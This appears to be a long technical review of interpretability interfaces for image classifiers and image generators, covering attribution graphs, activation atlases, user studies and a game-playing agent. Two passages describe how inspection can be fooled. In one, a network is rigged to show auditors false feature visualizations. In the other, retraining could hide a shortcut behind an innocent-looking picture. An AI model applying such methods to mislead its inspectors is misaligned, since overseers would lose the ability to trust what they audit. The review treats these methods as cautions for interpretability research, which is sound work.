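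Another graph is for an image of a hand with six fingers, for which the model gives a count of five. The graph links the image tokens to features for hands and the number five, and the researchers found no feature in it for six. Either the encoder didn't represent the extra finger clearly or the transformer didn't use that information. It's unclear which, because the graph starts from the encoder's output. Extending the graph back to the pixels would require transcoders in the encoder as well.

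### Tracing an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that turns noise into an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks process the image and the prompt in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both streams in the first 16 blocks. Each graph explains one feature, such as one for cat eyes, at one place and one step, instead of the whole image.

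A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature can appear at many positions. The program merges these copies by adding their contributions, which leaves about 1,000 nodes before pruning. Each merged node keeps a map of where its feature was active. Like the channel heatmaps in the 2018 interface, the map doesn't show where the feature mattered, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. An image feature is shown as a set of top images with the most active patches highlighted, and a text feature as a list of prompts with highlighted words.

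In the pruned graphs, the replacement leaves a larger gap for image features than for text features. Features account for 46% of an image feature's value before the rectifier, excluding a constant, and error nodes account for 30%. For text features, the share due to features is 84%.

The researchers tested the graphs by multiplying the activations of chosen features. People then judged the resulting images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The multipliers were often extreme. A factor of −80 reverses a feature's effect and makes it 80 times as strong, so these tests can confirm the direction of a link but not its size. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their examples, so the success rates don't show how often a typical graph leads to a useful intervention.

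The clearest result is that the prompt matters mostly in the early steps. The prompt stream's share of the contributions falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. Other methods had already shown this pattern, so it is a good check on the graphs.

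Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the graph chooses features better than simpler rules do. The model often generates a red stop sign when the prompt specifies a white one. The graph shows that text features for "stop sign" activate a red feature in the image stream, despite the influence of "white". The researchers suppressed this red feature together with three others, chosen in different ways, for eight such prompts with 30 images each.

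| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features produced the right colour more often than those from co-activation, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 percentage points when one person labelled the images and by 2.5 points when a vision-language model did. On two other image generators, where a model also did the labelling, the graph's features did better on both measures.

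The graph has a clearer advantage when a feature works by suppressing others. One text feature is active on the word "dog" and has negative links to cat features. Reversing it never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features did so in only 2.8% of images. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images, even with weaker multipliers. A list of the features most active on "dog" might include this feature, but it wouldn't show that the feature suppresses cat features.

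A link in the graph can also be too weak to be useful. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the model often generates a cat anyway, although text features for emptiness are active. Amplifying these features raised the share of images without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for the cat removed it from all 80 images.

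## The space of possible interfaces

Activation grids, channel rankings, neuron groups and attribution graphs differ in only a few design choices. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* organizes these choices into a grammar, which helps a designer compare existing interfaces and look for combinations nobody has tried.

### The grammar

An interface is a union of elements. Each element has content, a presentation and a substrate, and may also have operations:

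- The content is the kind of number on display, either activations or attribution.
- The presentation is how the content appears, either as feature visualizations or as ordinary graphics such as bars and heatmaps.
- The substrate is the layer that the content belongs to, broken into neurons, positions, channels or groups.
- Operations transform the content, for example by filtering it or projecting it onto another layer.

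The table describes some familiar interfaces in these terms.

| Interface | Content | Presentation | Substrate | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Feature visualizations | Hidden layer, as neurons | Sort by strength |
| Pixel saliency map | Attribution | Heatmap | Input, as pixels | None |
| Activation grid | Activations | Feature visualizations | Hidden layer, as positions | Scale by magnitude |
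| Channel ranking | Attribution | Feature visualizations | Hidden layer, as channels | Keep the highest scores |

GoogLeNet has nine modules, and a designer can break each one up in four ways. With two kinds of content and two styles of presentation, this gives 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible elements and 10,296 possible pairs, without counting operations. Most of these would be useless. The grammar has no rule for ranking them, so the designer needs to start from a question.

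### From a question to an interface

Suppose a user asks why the network chose "Labrador retriever" and not "tiger cat". The user wants reasons that a person can recognize, so the program might show the channels of mixed4d as feature visualizations. Explaining the choice also requires attribution, since a detector can be active without affecting the answer. Because the user is comparing two classes, the program ranks the channels by their scores for the difference between the two logits. The user may also want to know where a detector was active, so pointing at its picture brings up a heatmap over the photograph. The opening figure of the 2018 article works this way.

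Ranking by the difference hides features that support both classes about equally, but those features help explain why the network confused the two classes. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) examines a photograph of basketball that a network had classified as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to both logits: balls, jerseys, people in shirts, and limbs. One other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball".

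### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of the next table changes one choice in the Labrador interface and gives the question that the new version answers.

| Original choice | New choice | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between logits | Labrador logit | What supported "Labrador retriever", including features that cats share? |
| Attribution | Activations | What did the network detect, whether or not it mattered? |
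| Pictures | Bars | How large was each contribution? |
| Channels | Positions | Where was the evidence for one class over the other? |
| Channels | Groups | Which detectors were active together, and where? |
| mixed4d | mixed3b | Which textures and simple patterns favoured the Labrador? |
| Activation heatmap on hover | Contribution map on hover | Where did this detector affect the choice? |
| Logits as the target | A channel in the next layer as the target | Which detectors activated that channel? |

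The choices affect one another. Replacing pictures with bars makes contributions easier to compare, but the viewer then needs another way to find out what each channel detects. An interface can use both by placing a bar beside each picture.

### How many units to show

Few studies have measured how many units people can use. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that list named concepts, such as "bed" and "sofa", each with a positive or negative weight. One explanation of the answer "bedroom" listed 37 concepts, from +4.2 for "bed" to −0.1 for "flower".

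They divided 125 participants into groups. Three groups marked which concepts they could see in a photograph and then guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. The last column gives the accuracy of choosing the class that scored highest on the concepts these groups had marked. A fourth group saw only example images of each class.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognized | Correct class |
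|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were eight and 1.4 seconds when there were 32, so they probably checked each one less carefully when there were more. When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. Accuracy hardly changed, so the case for a limit rests on time, recognition and preference.

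*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses these results as a standard for its own explanations, most of which contain eight concepts or fewer. It cites eight as the number that gave the highest accuracy. However, accuracy with eight concepts was only 1.2 percentage points higher than with 32, and the standard deviation in each group was more than 20 points.

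The limit may also differ for pictures of channels. The program already computes which channels are active, so viewers don't have to check. But they have to work out what each picture shows, which may be harder than reading a word.

A short list can also leave out too many channels to account for the model's output. In Fong and colleagues' example, it took 25 channels of mixed4d to restore the class score, so a list of eight would have left out most of them.

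Limiting the display to one unit per region has a similar drawback. The concept atlas of Achtibat and colleagues divides a photograph into regions and labels each with its most relevant channel. In their photograph of a northern flicker, the "red spot" channel ranked second in the tail, where the bird has a red stripe. Readers can see that channel there because the second-ranked channels are also displayed.

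### The hidden remainder and negative scores

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adopts a principle from data visualization research that the information shown should not lead users to false conclusions about what is not shown. A list of top scores can easily mislead users this way. In Lucid's photograph of a dog and a cat, the two groups that most favoured the Labrador over the tiger cat had scores of 4.25 and 4.07, or 8.32 together, but the other four groups brought the total down to 4.54.

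An interface that shows only the top two groups should therefore add an "all others" bar of −3.78. Splitting this bar into its positive part, 0.82, and its negative part, −4.60, is better. The single bar would look the same if the hidden groups contributed 50 and −53.78, and in that case the short list would be a much poorer explanation.

These totals still leave out whatever the factorization failed to reproduce. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the network itself. Its later layers receive only the features of a sparse autoencoder, and its ordinary layers are replaced by B-cos layers, whose units compute

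$$\hat{\mathbf w}^{\top}\mathbf x\;|\cos(\mathbf x,\hat{\mathbf w})|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf w}$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $B$ is a constant. For a given input, the second factor is just a number, so the unit acts as a weighted sum. The whole network then reduces to a weighted sum of its concepts, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. An "all others" bar can therefore be exact too. Adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without it.

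Even when the scores sum exactly, a concept's score may not predict the effect of removing it, because the weights depend on the input. Still, the logit fell faster when the researchers deleted concepts in order of their contributions than when they used several other importance scores to set the order. They also found a few concepts that contribute to every decision. These would take up space in any list for a single class but could largely cancel when two classes are compared.

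Negative scores also matter when choosing how to rank groups. If an interface had room for only three groups from the dog and cat photograph, ranking by signed score would show groups 1, 2 and 3, which are all evidence for the Labrador. Ranking by absolute value would replace group 3 (0.78) with group 6 (−2.89), the strongest evidence for the cat.

In a comparison of two classes, a negative score clearly means that the feature favours the other class. With a single logit, the picture beside a negative score in a layer like mixed4d shows something the network detected that counted against the class, but a viewer could misread it as something the photograph lacks. Separate lists headed "for" and "against" would make the meaning clearer than a minus sign does.

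### Tests on users

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its interfaces speculative and includes no user study. Few later studies vary one of these design choices while keeping the others fixed.

*FaCT* includes a user study with 38 volunteers, who saw the ten images that most activated a concept and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. For some concepts, the images came with heatmaps of the pixels that activated the concept. The heatmaps raised the average rating, by about half a point for concepts in early layers. The largest gains were for low-level patterns that are hard to pick out of a whole photograph, such as upward-facing curves, whose rating rose by 2.5 points.

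The published comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Some of those low ratings were probably due to chance and would have risen anyway, so the true gain may be smaller. Ratings also don't measure whether people understood a concept correctly. In Achtibat and colleagues' study, the most confident group did little better than guessing.

Attribution can also be part of the feature visualization itself. Fel and colleagues averaged the pixel gradients over the whole optimization and used the result to make unimportant parts of the picture transparent. In their study of 174 people, the transparent version did not help participants predict the network's behaviour significantly better than the plain version.

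*VITAL* (2025) compares styles of feature visualization in a study with 58 people, who judged how well pictures of an inner neuron matched photographs that strongly activated it. Participants judged VITAL's pictures to be better matches than older ones, which often contain repetitive patterns. This shows that the pictures resemble dataset examples, but not that viewers learn anything from them that they couldn't learn from the examples.

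Other studies have had less encouraging results for explanations in general. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested two methods on artificial images with known biases, and neither was significantly better than a simple baseline. Users struggled to interpret the concepts that one program had discovered. The paper does not establish which visual design works best for a given method.

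Showing people several explanations of a model gives them more information but may overload them. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), which proposes a separate grammar for interactive explanations, asked participants what they thought of seeing several explanations. Of the 19 who described benefits, 18 mentioned having more information, and 15 of the 21 who answered a question about drawbacks mentioned the risk of mental overload. These are opinions, so they don't show at what point more explanations make people's decisions worse.

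### Activation atlases

All the interfaces so far explain one photograph at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines a million photographs into one map of a layer:

1. Run each photograph through the network and record the activation vector at one random position, away from the edges.
2. Compute each vector's attribution to all 1,000 classes using gradient times activation, with a smoothed gradient for max pooling.
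3. Place the million vectors on a flat map with a dimensionality reduction method called UMAP, which puts similar vectors close together.
4. Divide the map into a grid and average the activation vectors in each cell.
5. Optimize a picture for each average, and label the cell with the class that has the highest average attribution.

To make the pictures, the program maximizes

$$\frac{(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf v)^{n+1}}{(\|\mathbf h\|\,\|\mathbf v\|)^n}=(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf v)\cos^n\theta,$$

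where $\mathbf v$ is the cell's average vector, $\mathbf h$ is the activation vector of the image being optimized, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The cosine favours images that activate the channels in the right proportions over images that strongly activate only some of them.

In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads occupy one corner, with fur and then legs below them. Sand blends into beaches and open water. The labels come from attribution, so they can differ from what the picture shows. A patch of water may have the label "starfish", because water is evidence for a starfish.

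A label summarizes the effects of activations in many different photographs, so it also doesn't quite describe the average activation vector shown in the picture. Suppose a cell contains two activations of a single channel, 1 and 3, with gradients of 1 and −1 for some class. The scores are 1 and −3, which average −1. Multiplying the average activation, 2, by the average gradient, 0, would give a score of zero. In early layers, activations have weak and inconsistent effects on the classes, which makes the labels fairly arbitrary.

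The label also shows only the class that a cell supports most. In mixed4d, a cluster of windows strongly supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more. To study one class, a user can fade the cells that contribute less to it. For "fireboat", windows, cranes and water stay visible. Cells that count against the class become fully transparent, so they look the same as irrelevant ones. Distill, the journal that published the atlas, also hosts a version with a filter for negative influence.

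To compare two classes across many images, the program positions each activation horizontally by the difference between its attribution scores for the two classes, and groups similar activations vertically. In a comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one visualization on the shark side resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching of a baseball.

The researchers then pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's prediction changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five predictions changed to the intended class. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to about one in two.

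This is unusually direct evidence that an interface can help people predict a network's behaviour. But the researchers chose the examples by hand, and they note that not every comparison leads to a successful patch.

An atlas depends heavily on the size of its grid. The online version offers grids from 20 × 20 to 320 × 320. If a million activations were spread evenly, each cell would average together about 2,500 activations on the coarsest grid and about 10 on the finest. Large cells can hide a rare but important feature, while small ones produce more pictures than anyone can examine. The map also depends on the settings of the dimensionality reduction. Similar features appear at unrelated places in the atlases of different layers.

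Hamblin and colleagues build the atlas from attributions instead of activations. Their version explains a single unit, so two images are close together if they excite or inhibit that unit for similar reasons. From 100,000 images, they keep the 10,000 with the largest attribution vectors. Each cell's picture shows both what excites the unit and what inhibits it, and the colour of the cell's border shows how strongly the picture itself activates the unit. This reveals cases where inhibition keeps a response moderate, which a gallery of the unit's strongest examples would miss.

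*ChannelExplorer* (2025) instead presents comparisons between images as ordinary charts: a scatterplot of their activations, a heatmap of channels, and a table of how much their active channels overlap. If two photographs each activate 20 channels and share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 30 distinct channels, or one third. High overlap between two kinds of shark can quickly reveal a likely reason the model confuses them, but the charts don't show what the shared channels detect.

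### Training examples, other models and weights

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also proposes new substrates. One is the set of training examples. Unlike dataset examples, which show what activates a finished detector, influential training examples show which images shaped it. Koh and Liang developed a way to estimate this influence in 2017. For a training example $z$ and a target $T$, the estimate is

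$$-\nabla_\theta T^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. The result approximates how fast the target would change if the example counted for more in training.

The article describes three hypothetical interfaces of this kind. An interface that targets the Labrador logit would find the training images that most affected the classification. One that targets the floppy ear channel's activation would find the images that made the detector respond to this photograph. One that targets the channel's attribution score would find the images that made floppy ears increase the Labrador logit. The main obstacle is the size of $H$, which has a row and a column for each of the network's millions of weights.

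Another extension is to compare models, for example before and after retraining. Matching their units is difficult because channel 237 in one network has no particular relation to channel 237 in another. A program could pair channels whose activations rise and fall together on the same photographs, but one channel may correspond to a mixture of several in the other network. Activation atlases don't solve this problem, since even the atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare.

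With the weights as a substrate, users could change the network as well as inspect it. Attribution scores are differentiable, so if a user marked a watermark detector as a bad reason for the answer "safe", further training could penalize its score. The article warns that this might only make the network look right in the interface. For example, the network could move the watermark information to a channel whose picture shows a metal door. The interface would then display a convincing explanation while the classifier still relied on the watermark.

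## Whether the picture describes what the channel does

An interface can attach a correct score to a misleading picture. Suppose a channel responds to both cats and cars, and its feature visualization shows a cat's face. In a photograph of a street, a parked car activates the channel, which raises the "taxi" logit by 2. The interface displays the cat's face with a score of 2, so a viewer wrongly concludes that something catlike counted as evidence for a taxi.

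The picture explains the score only if the channel responds to one kind of thing, the picture shows that thing, and that thing made the channel matter on this photograph. Each assumption can fail separately.

### Channels that respond to several things

Many of GoogLeNet's neurons seem to have a consistent meaning, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also reports many without a clear one, including some that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

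The article suggests that an interface could show several varied pictures for each channel, or replace the channels with directions that separate the meanings. Several pictures would show the viewer that the channel responds to both cats and cars, but the viewer would still have to work out which of them activated it in this photograph. A direction that responds only to cars would remove the ambiguity.

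Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find learned directions easier to understand than channels. For each of 80 channels in a ResNet-50, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to find ten directions in that layer's activations. They then paired the channel with the direction that was most often strongest on those images.

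Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or direction, next to nine contrasting images. They chose which of two new images matched the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, the contrasting images often showed different subjects, so someone could rule out a photograph of a monkey, for example, without knowing what pattern activated the channel or direction. The next two experiments therefore used contrasting images from the same or related categories.

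| Experiment | Channels | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, related subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, related subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions did significantly better than channels in every experiment. People understood the directions better in deeper layers, while channels showed no significant trend with depth. The directions were at least as important to the output as the channels, as measured by gradient times activation, so the gain in clarity did not come from choosing directions that the network barely uses.

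Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each direction was spread over the channels, on a scale from 0 for an even spread over the whole layer to 1 for a single channel. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer with 528 channels, like mixed4d, a direction spread evenly over about 200 channels would score 0.40. One picture per channel is therefore a poor match for directions this spread out.

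The advantage of 4 to 9 percentage points is modest, and the researchers believe some trials could still be solved from the images' subject alone. They also extracted each direction from one channel's top images, whereas an interface would usually factorize a whole photograph or a large dataset. All the examples were real images, so the experiments don't show whether an optimized picture of a direction is clearer than one of a channel.

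### Optimized pictures as an aid to prediction

If a picture shows what a channel responds to, it should help people predict the channel's activation on new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to test this for hidden channels, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used GoogLeNet and the optimization method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel, either optimized pictures or real images from the dataset, and chose which of two photographs activated it strongly.

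| Reference images | Optimized | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for strong and nine for weak activation, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| The same, 23 other participants | 72% | 91% |
| One for strong activation, the same 23 participants | 64% | 73% |

Participants did little better than guessing without any references, so the optimized pictures do contain useful information. Real images were more informative, and participants who used them were also faster and more confident. Experts did no better than laypeople. Channels that the researchers picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, so an unlucky choice of channels doesn't explain the low scores.

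The single-picture result matters most for the 2018 interfaces, which usually show one optimized picture per channel. An accuracy of 64% is low, especially since one photograph in each pair activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. Real photographs may have an advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. But Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mostly meant for natural inputs, and interfaces like these explain photographs.

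The main argument for optimized pictures was that they separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it, such as a dog from its tennis ball. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different area of each with a grey or coloured square. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

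With 50 participants in each condition, accuracy was 60% without references, about 67% with optimized pictures, and 66% to 67% with real images or a mixture of both. Simple rules that ignore the channel, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, reached 63%. The optimized pictures therefore helped slightly but showed no advantage over real images in identifying causes. However, the test was coarse. Each square was 90 pixels wide, which would cover about a sixth of GoogLeNet's input, so it could rarely separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face.

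Both studies tested pictures made with the 2017 method. The newer pictures by Fel and colleagues did help people predict activations, but those of output classes rather than hidden channels. Optimization can also fail more completely, as it did on a game-playing agent.

### Networks altered to produce false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a channel's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They altered GoogLeNet so that a unit for feathers had the feature visualization of a doughnut. Let $F$ be the original feather unit, $D$ the doughnut unit, and $E$ a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized picture. With a large constant $k$, the altered unit computes

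$$A=\text{ReLU}(D-kE)+\text{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big).$$

On a photograph, $E=1$ pushes the doughnut term below zero, leaving $A=F$. During optimization, $E=0$ removes the feather term, leaving $A=D$. Optimization starts from noise, which doesn't resemble a photograph, so the gradient points towards a doughnut from the first step.

The researchers used this circuit to swap the pictures of all the units in the last layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier made a few mistakes. They could also replace the pictures with an arbitrary image, such as the Mona Lisa.

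Their other method needs no classifier. They added a term to each channel in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the term stayed at zero on photographs. Optimized pictures activate channels much more strongly than photographs do, so the term is no longer zero and determines what the picture looks like. All 512 channels ended up with nearly identical pictures, while accuracy did not change.

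These methods require control of the network, so they matter most for an auditor who relies on pictures to inspect someone else's model. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether such deception will become realistic. To look for a similar mismatch in an unaltered GoogLeNet, they optimized pictures for its classes and compared each layer's activations for these pictures with its activations for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and became more similar to photographs of the class only in the last third.

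Geirhos and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The pictures in the 2020 study raised people's accuracy on photographs from near chance to 82%. Geirhos and colleagues also count every unit in a layer in their comparison, so a picture could activate the important detectors and still score low because it lacks a natural background. Their result does show that a picture can produce the right output through mostly unusual activations in the earlier layers.

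### What a maximum leaves out

An optimized picture shows what activates a unit most, but reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images that maximize and minimize a unit's activation, along with both values, does not guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing halfway between those values.

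Even a weighted sum of two inputs shows the problem. Let $x_1$ be the strength of a floppy ear and $x_2$ the strength of fur, both between 0 and 1, and compare

$$f=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad g=0.1x_1+0.9x_2.$$

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when the ear and the fur are at full strength, so the optimized picture for either would show a furry floppy ear. But an ear without fur gives 0.9 for $f$ and 0.1 for $g$. The picture doesn't show that $f$ depends almost entirely on the ear and $g$ on the fur.

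The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable. Still, it means we can't be sure what a channel does from its picture alone, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend using pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also recommend showing dataset examples alongside the pictures, although other researchers have found ways to manipulate those examples too.

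### Real images and their backgrounds

Dataset examples can mislead even without manipulation. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models to describe sparse autoencoder features from the five images that activated each one most. One feature was described as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The researchers then gave the model a blank white image and added the feature's direction to the image encoder's activations. The model now described thin, intertwined branches with dark berries. The bird had appeared in the top images but was probably not what activated the feature.

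The researchers checked the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. When the top images included heatmaps of the feature's activation, the model described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. When the researchers covered everything outside the active areas, this happened in 23 cases for one model and 19 for another. It never happened with the blank image.

The sample overstates how common the mistake is, and the viewer was a model instead of a person. Still, the difference suggests that an interface should crop or mask its dataset examples instead of relying on a heatmap to direct attention. The blank-image method can't fully replace top images, because its descriptions did worse on most other measures. Using both gave the best results.

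### Images on which the channel mattered

A channel can be most active on images where it has little effect. Suppose the cat-and-car channel has a total activation of 10 on a cat photograph and 6 on a taxi photograph. If the gradient of the "taxi" logit with respect to the channel is 0 on the cat photograph and 0.5 on the taxi photograph, the channel's scores are 0 and 3. Ranking examples by activation would put the cat photograph first, but the taxi photograph shows how the network uses the channel to recognize taxis.

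Achtibat and colleagues select examples this way in a method they call relevance maximization, which accompanies their Concept Relevance Propagation heatmaps. Standard selection looks for images $x$ with a large total activation $\sum_i a_i(x)$ over the channel's positions. Relevance maximization instead looks for a large value of

$$T_k(x)=\sum_i R_i(x\mid k),$$

where $R_i(x\mid k)$ is the relevance of position $i$ to class $k$. Either method can use the largest value at any position instead of the sum, which favours images where the pattern appears in one small area.

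The result depends on the class, so the same channel can have one set of examples for "taxi" and another for "tabby cat". An interface that explains a "taxi" score would then show cars next to the channel. In VGG-16, the images that most activated the watermark channel suggested white strokes in general, while the images on which it was most relevant showed that the network mainly used it for written characters. One of the button channels was active on both laptops and remote controls but mattered most for typewriter keyboards.

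The drawback is that the examples now depend on the attribution method. If saturation gives the clearest floppy ears a score near zero, relevance maximization will leave them out, and the viewer will get a distorted idea of the channel as well as a wrong score. Examples chosen by activation don't have this problem, so an interface could show both sets.

Neither set proves what the channel responded to in the photograph being explained. A user could test that by covering the dog's ear and running the network again. If the channel's activation and the "Labrador retriever" logit both fall, the ear was probably involved, although the covering itself could also affect the network.

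### A test on newer vision models

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) extended these human studies to six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which are trained broadly and then adapted to many tasks.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. For each of 559 photographs, they used gradient times activation to choose the three features that contributed most to its classification. Participants saw an optimized picture of a feature, nine real images that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in those images. In one experiment, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

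The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the feature's images according to CLIP, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
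| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on location and on both measures of description. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them. Colin and colleagues conclude that a more capable model is not necessarily easier to interpret. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict its scores, but models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six models.

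The size of the gap also depends on how the heatmaps used to score the clicks are made. With a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 on location shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. Because every participant saw optimized pictures, real images and heatmaps together, the study doesn't show how much the optimized pictures helped.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the older task of choosing between two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should contain almost no information about the channel. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images.

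This may partly explain why real images did better in the 2020 study, since real examples of weak activation probably make it easier to rule out answers than optimized ones do. Real images also did better when participants saw only one strongly activating image, but by 9 points instead of 19.

### Imperfect detectors

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* responds to such doubts by arguing that "features do not need to be flawless detectors" to be useful, and that it can be interesting to see when one misfires. For example, a floppy ear detector might activate on a folded cushion and raise the "Labrador retriever" logit. The interface would show a picture of an ear next to a heatmap over the cushion, and the viewer would correctly conclude that the network had confused the two.

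This reply works for a detector that makes occasional mistakes, but not for a channel with two meanings. If a channel normally responds to both cats and cars, showing a picture of a cat next to a heatmap over a car makes the response to the car look like a mistake. To tell the cases apart, the viewer needs to see a wide range of the channel's dataset examples. If cars are common among the images that activate it strongly, the picture of the cat is incomplete, but if they are rare and activate it only weakly, the channel probably responded to the car by mistake.

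## A complete interface tested on a game-playing agent

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues built an interface for a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The interface combines attribution, groups of channels, and pictures of what each group responds to. They tested it by changing the network's weights so that the agent could no longer use a chosen feature, and counting how often the agent failed.

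Such direct tests were rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, only three of which came with more direct experimental evidence. They also tested the popular claim that an agent playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learns to aim at tunnels through the bricks. A saliency map highlighted a tunnel, as the claim would suggest. But when they mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side, the map did not highlight it there.

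### The game and the network

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the right end of the level. The game generates a new layout for each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

The network receives one 64 × 64 pixel frame at a time and has no memory. The shade of two small squares in the top left corner shows the agent's velocity. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a value function, which estimates the probability of reaching the coin, with a small discount for the time it will take. After about two billion timesteps of training, the agent failed fewer than 1% of levels.

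Hilton and colleagues designed the network to be easier to interpret. Its pooling windows don't overlap, which avoids checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Pooling takes the square root of the summed squares instead of the maximum, so the true gradient divides credit among the inputs in proportion to their activations, as the 2018 interface's corrected gradient did. They also used five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, called 2b. The network has no skip connections, so all the information it uses from a frame passes through 2b's 32 channels.

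### How the interface works

The program computes integrated gradients from layer 2b to the value function, with a baseline of zero. Hilton and colleagues describe positive scores as "good news" for the agent and negative scores as "bad news", so a coin should get a positive score and a buzzsaw a negative one.

The researchers found the features by applying non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the attributions from a few thousand frames. Each row of the input matrix held the 32 channel scores at one position in one frame, with positive and negative scores in separate rows. They had first tried factorizing the activations, but many of the resulting 16 directions described scenery, such as the ends of platforms or the corner of a box. With attributions, four directions were enough to pick out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Each of these directions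 was close to a single channel, so the factorization mainly selected the channels that mattered.

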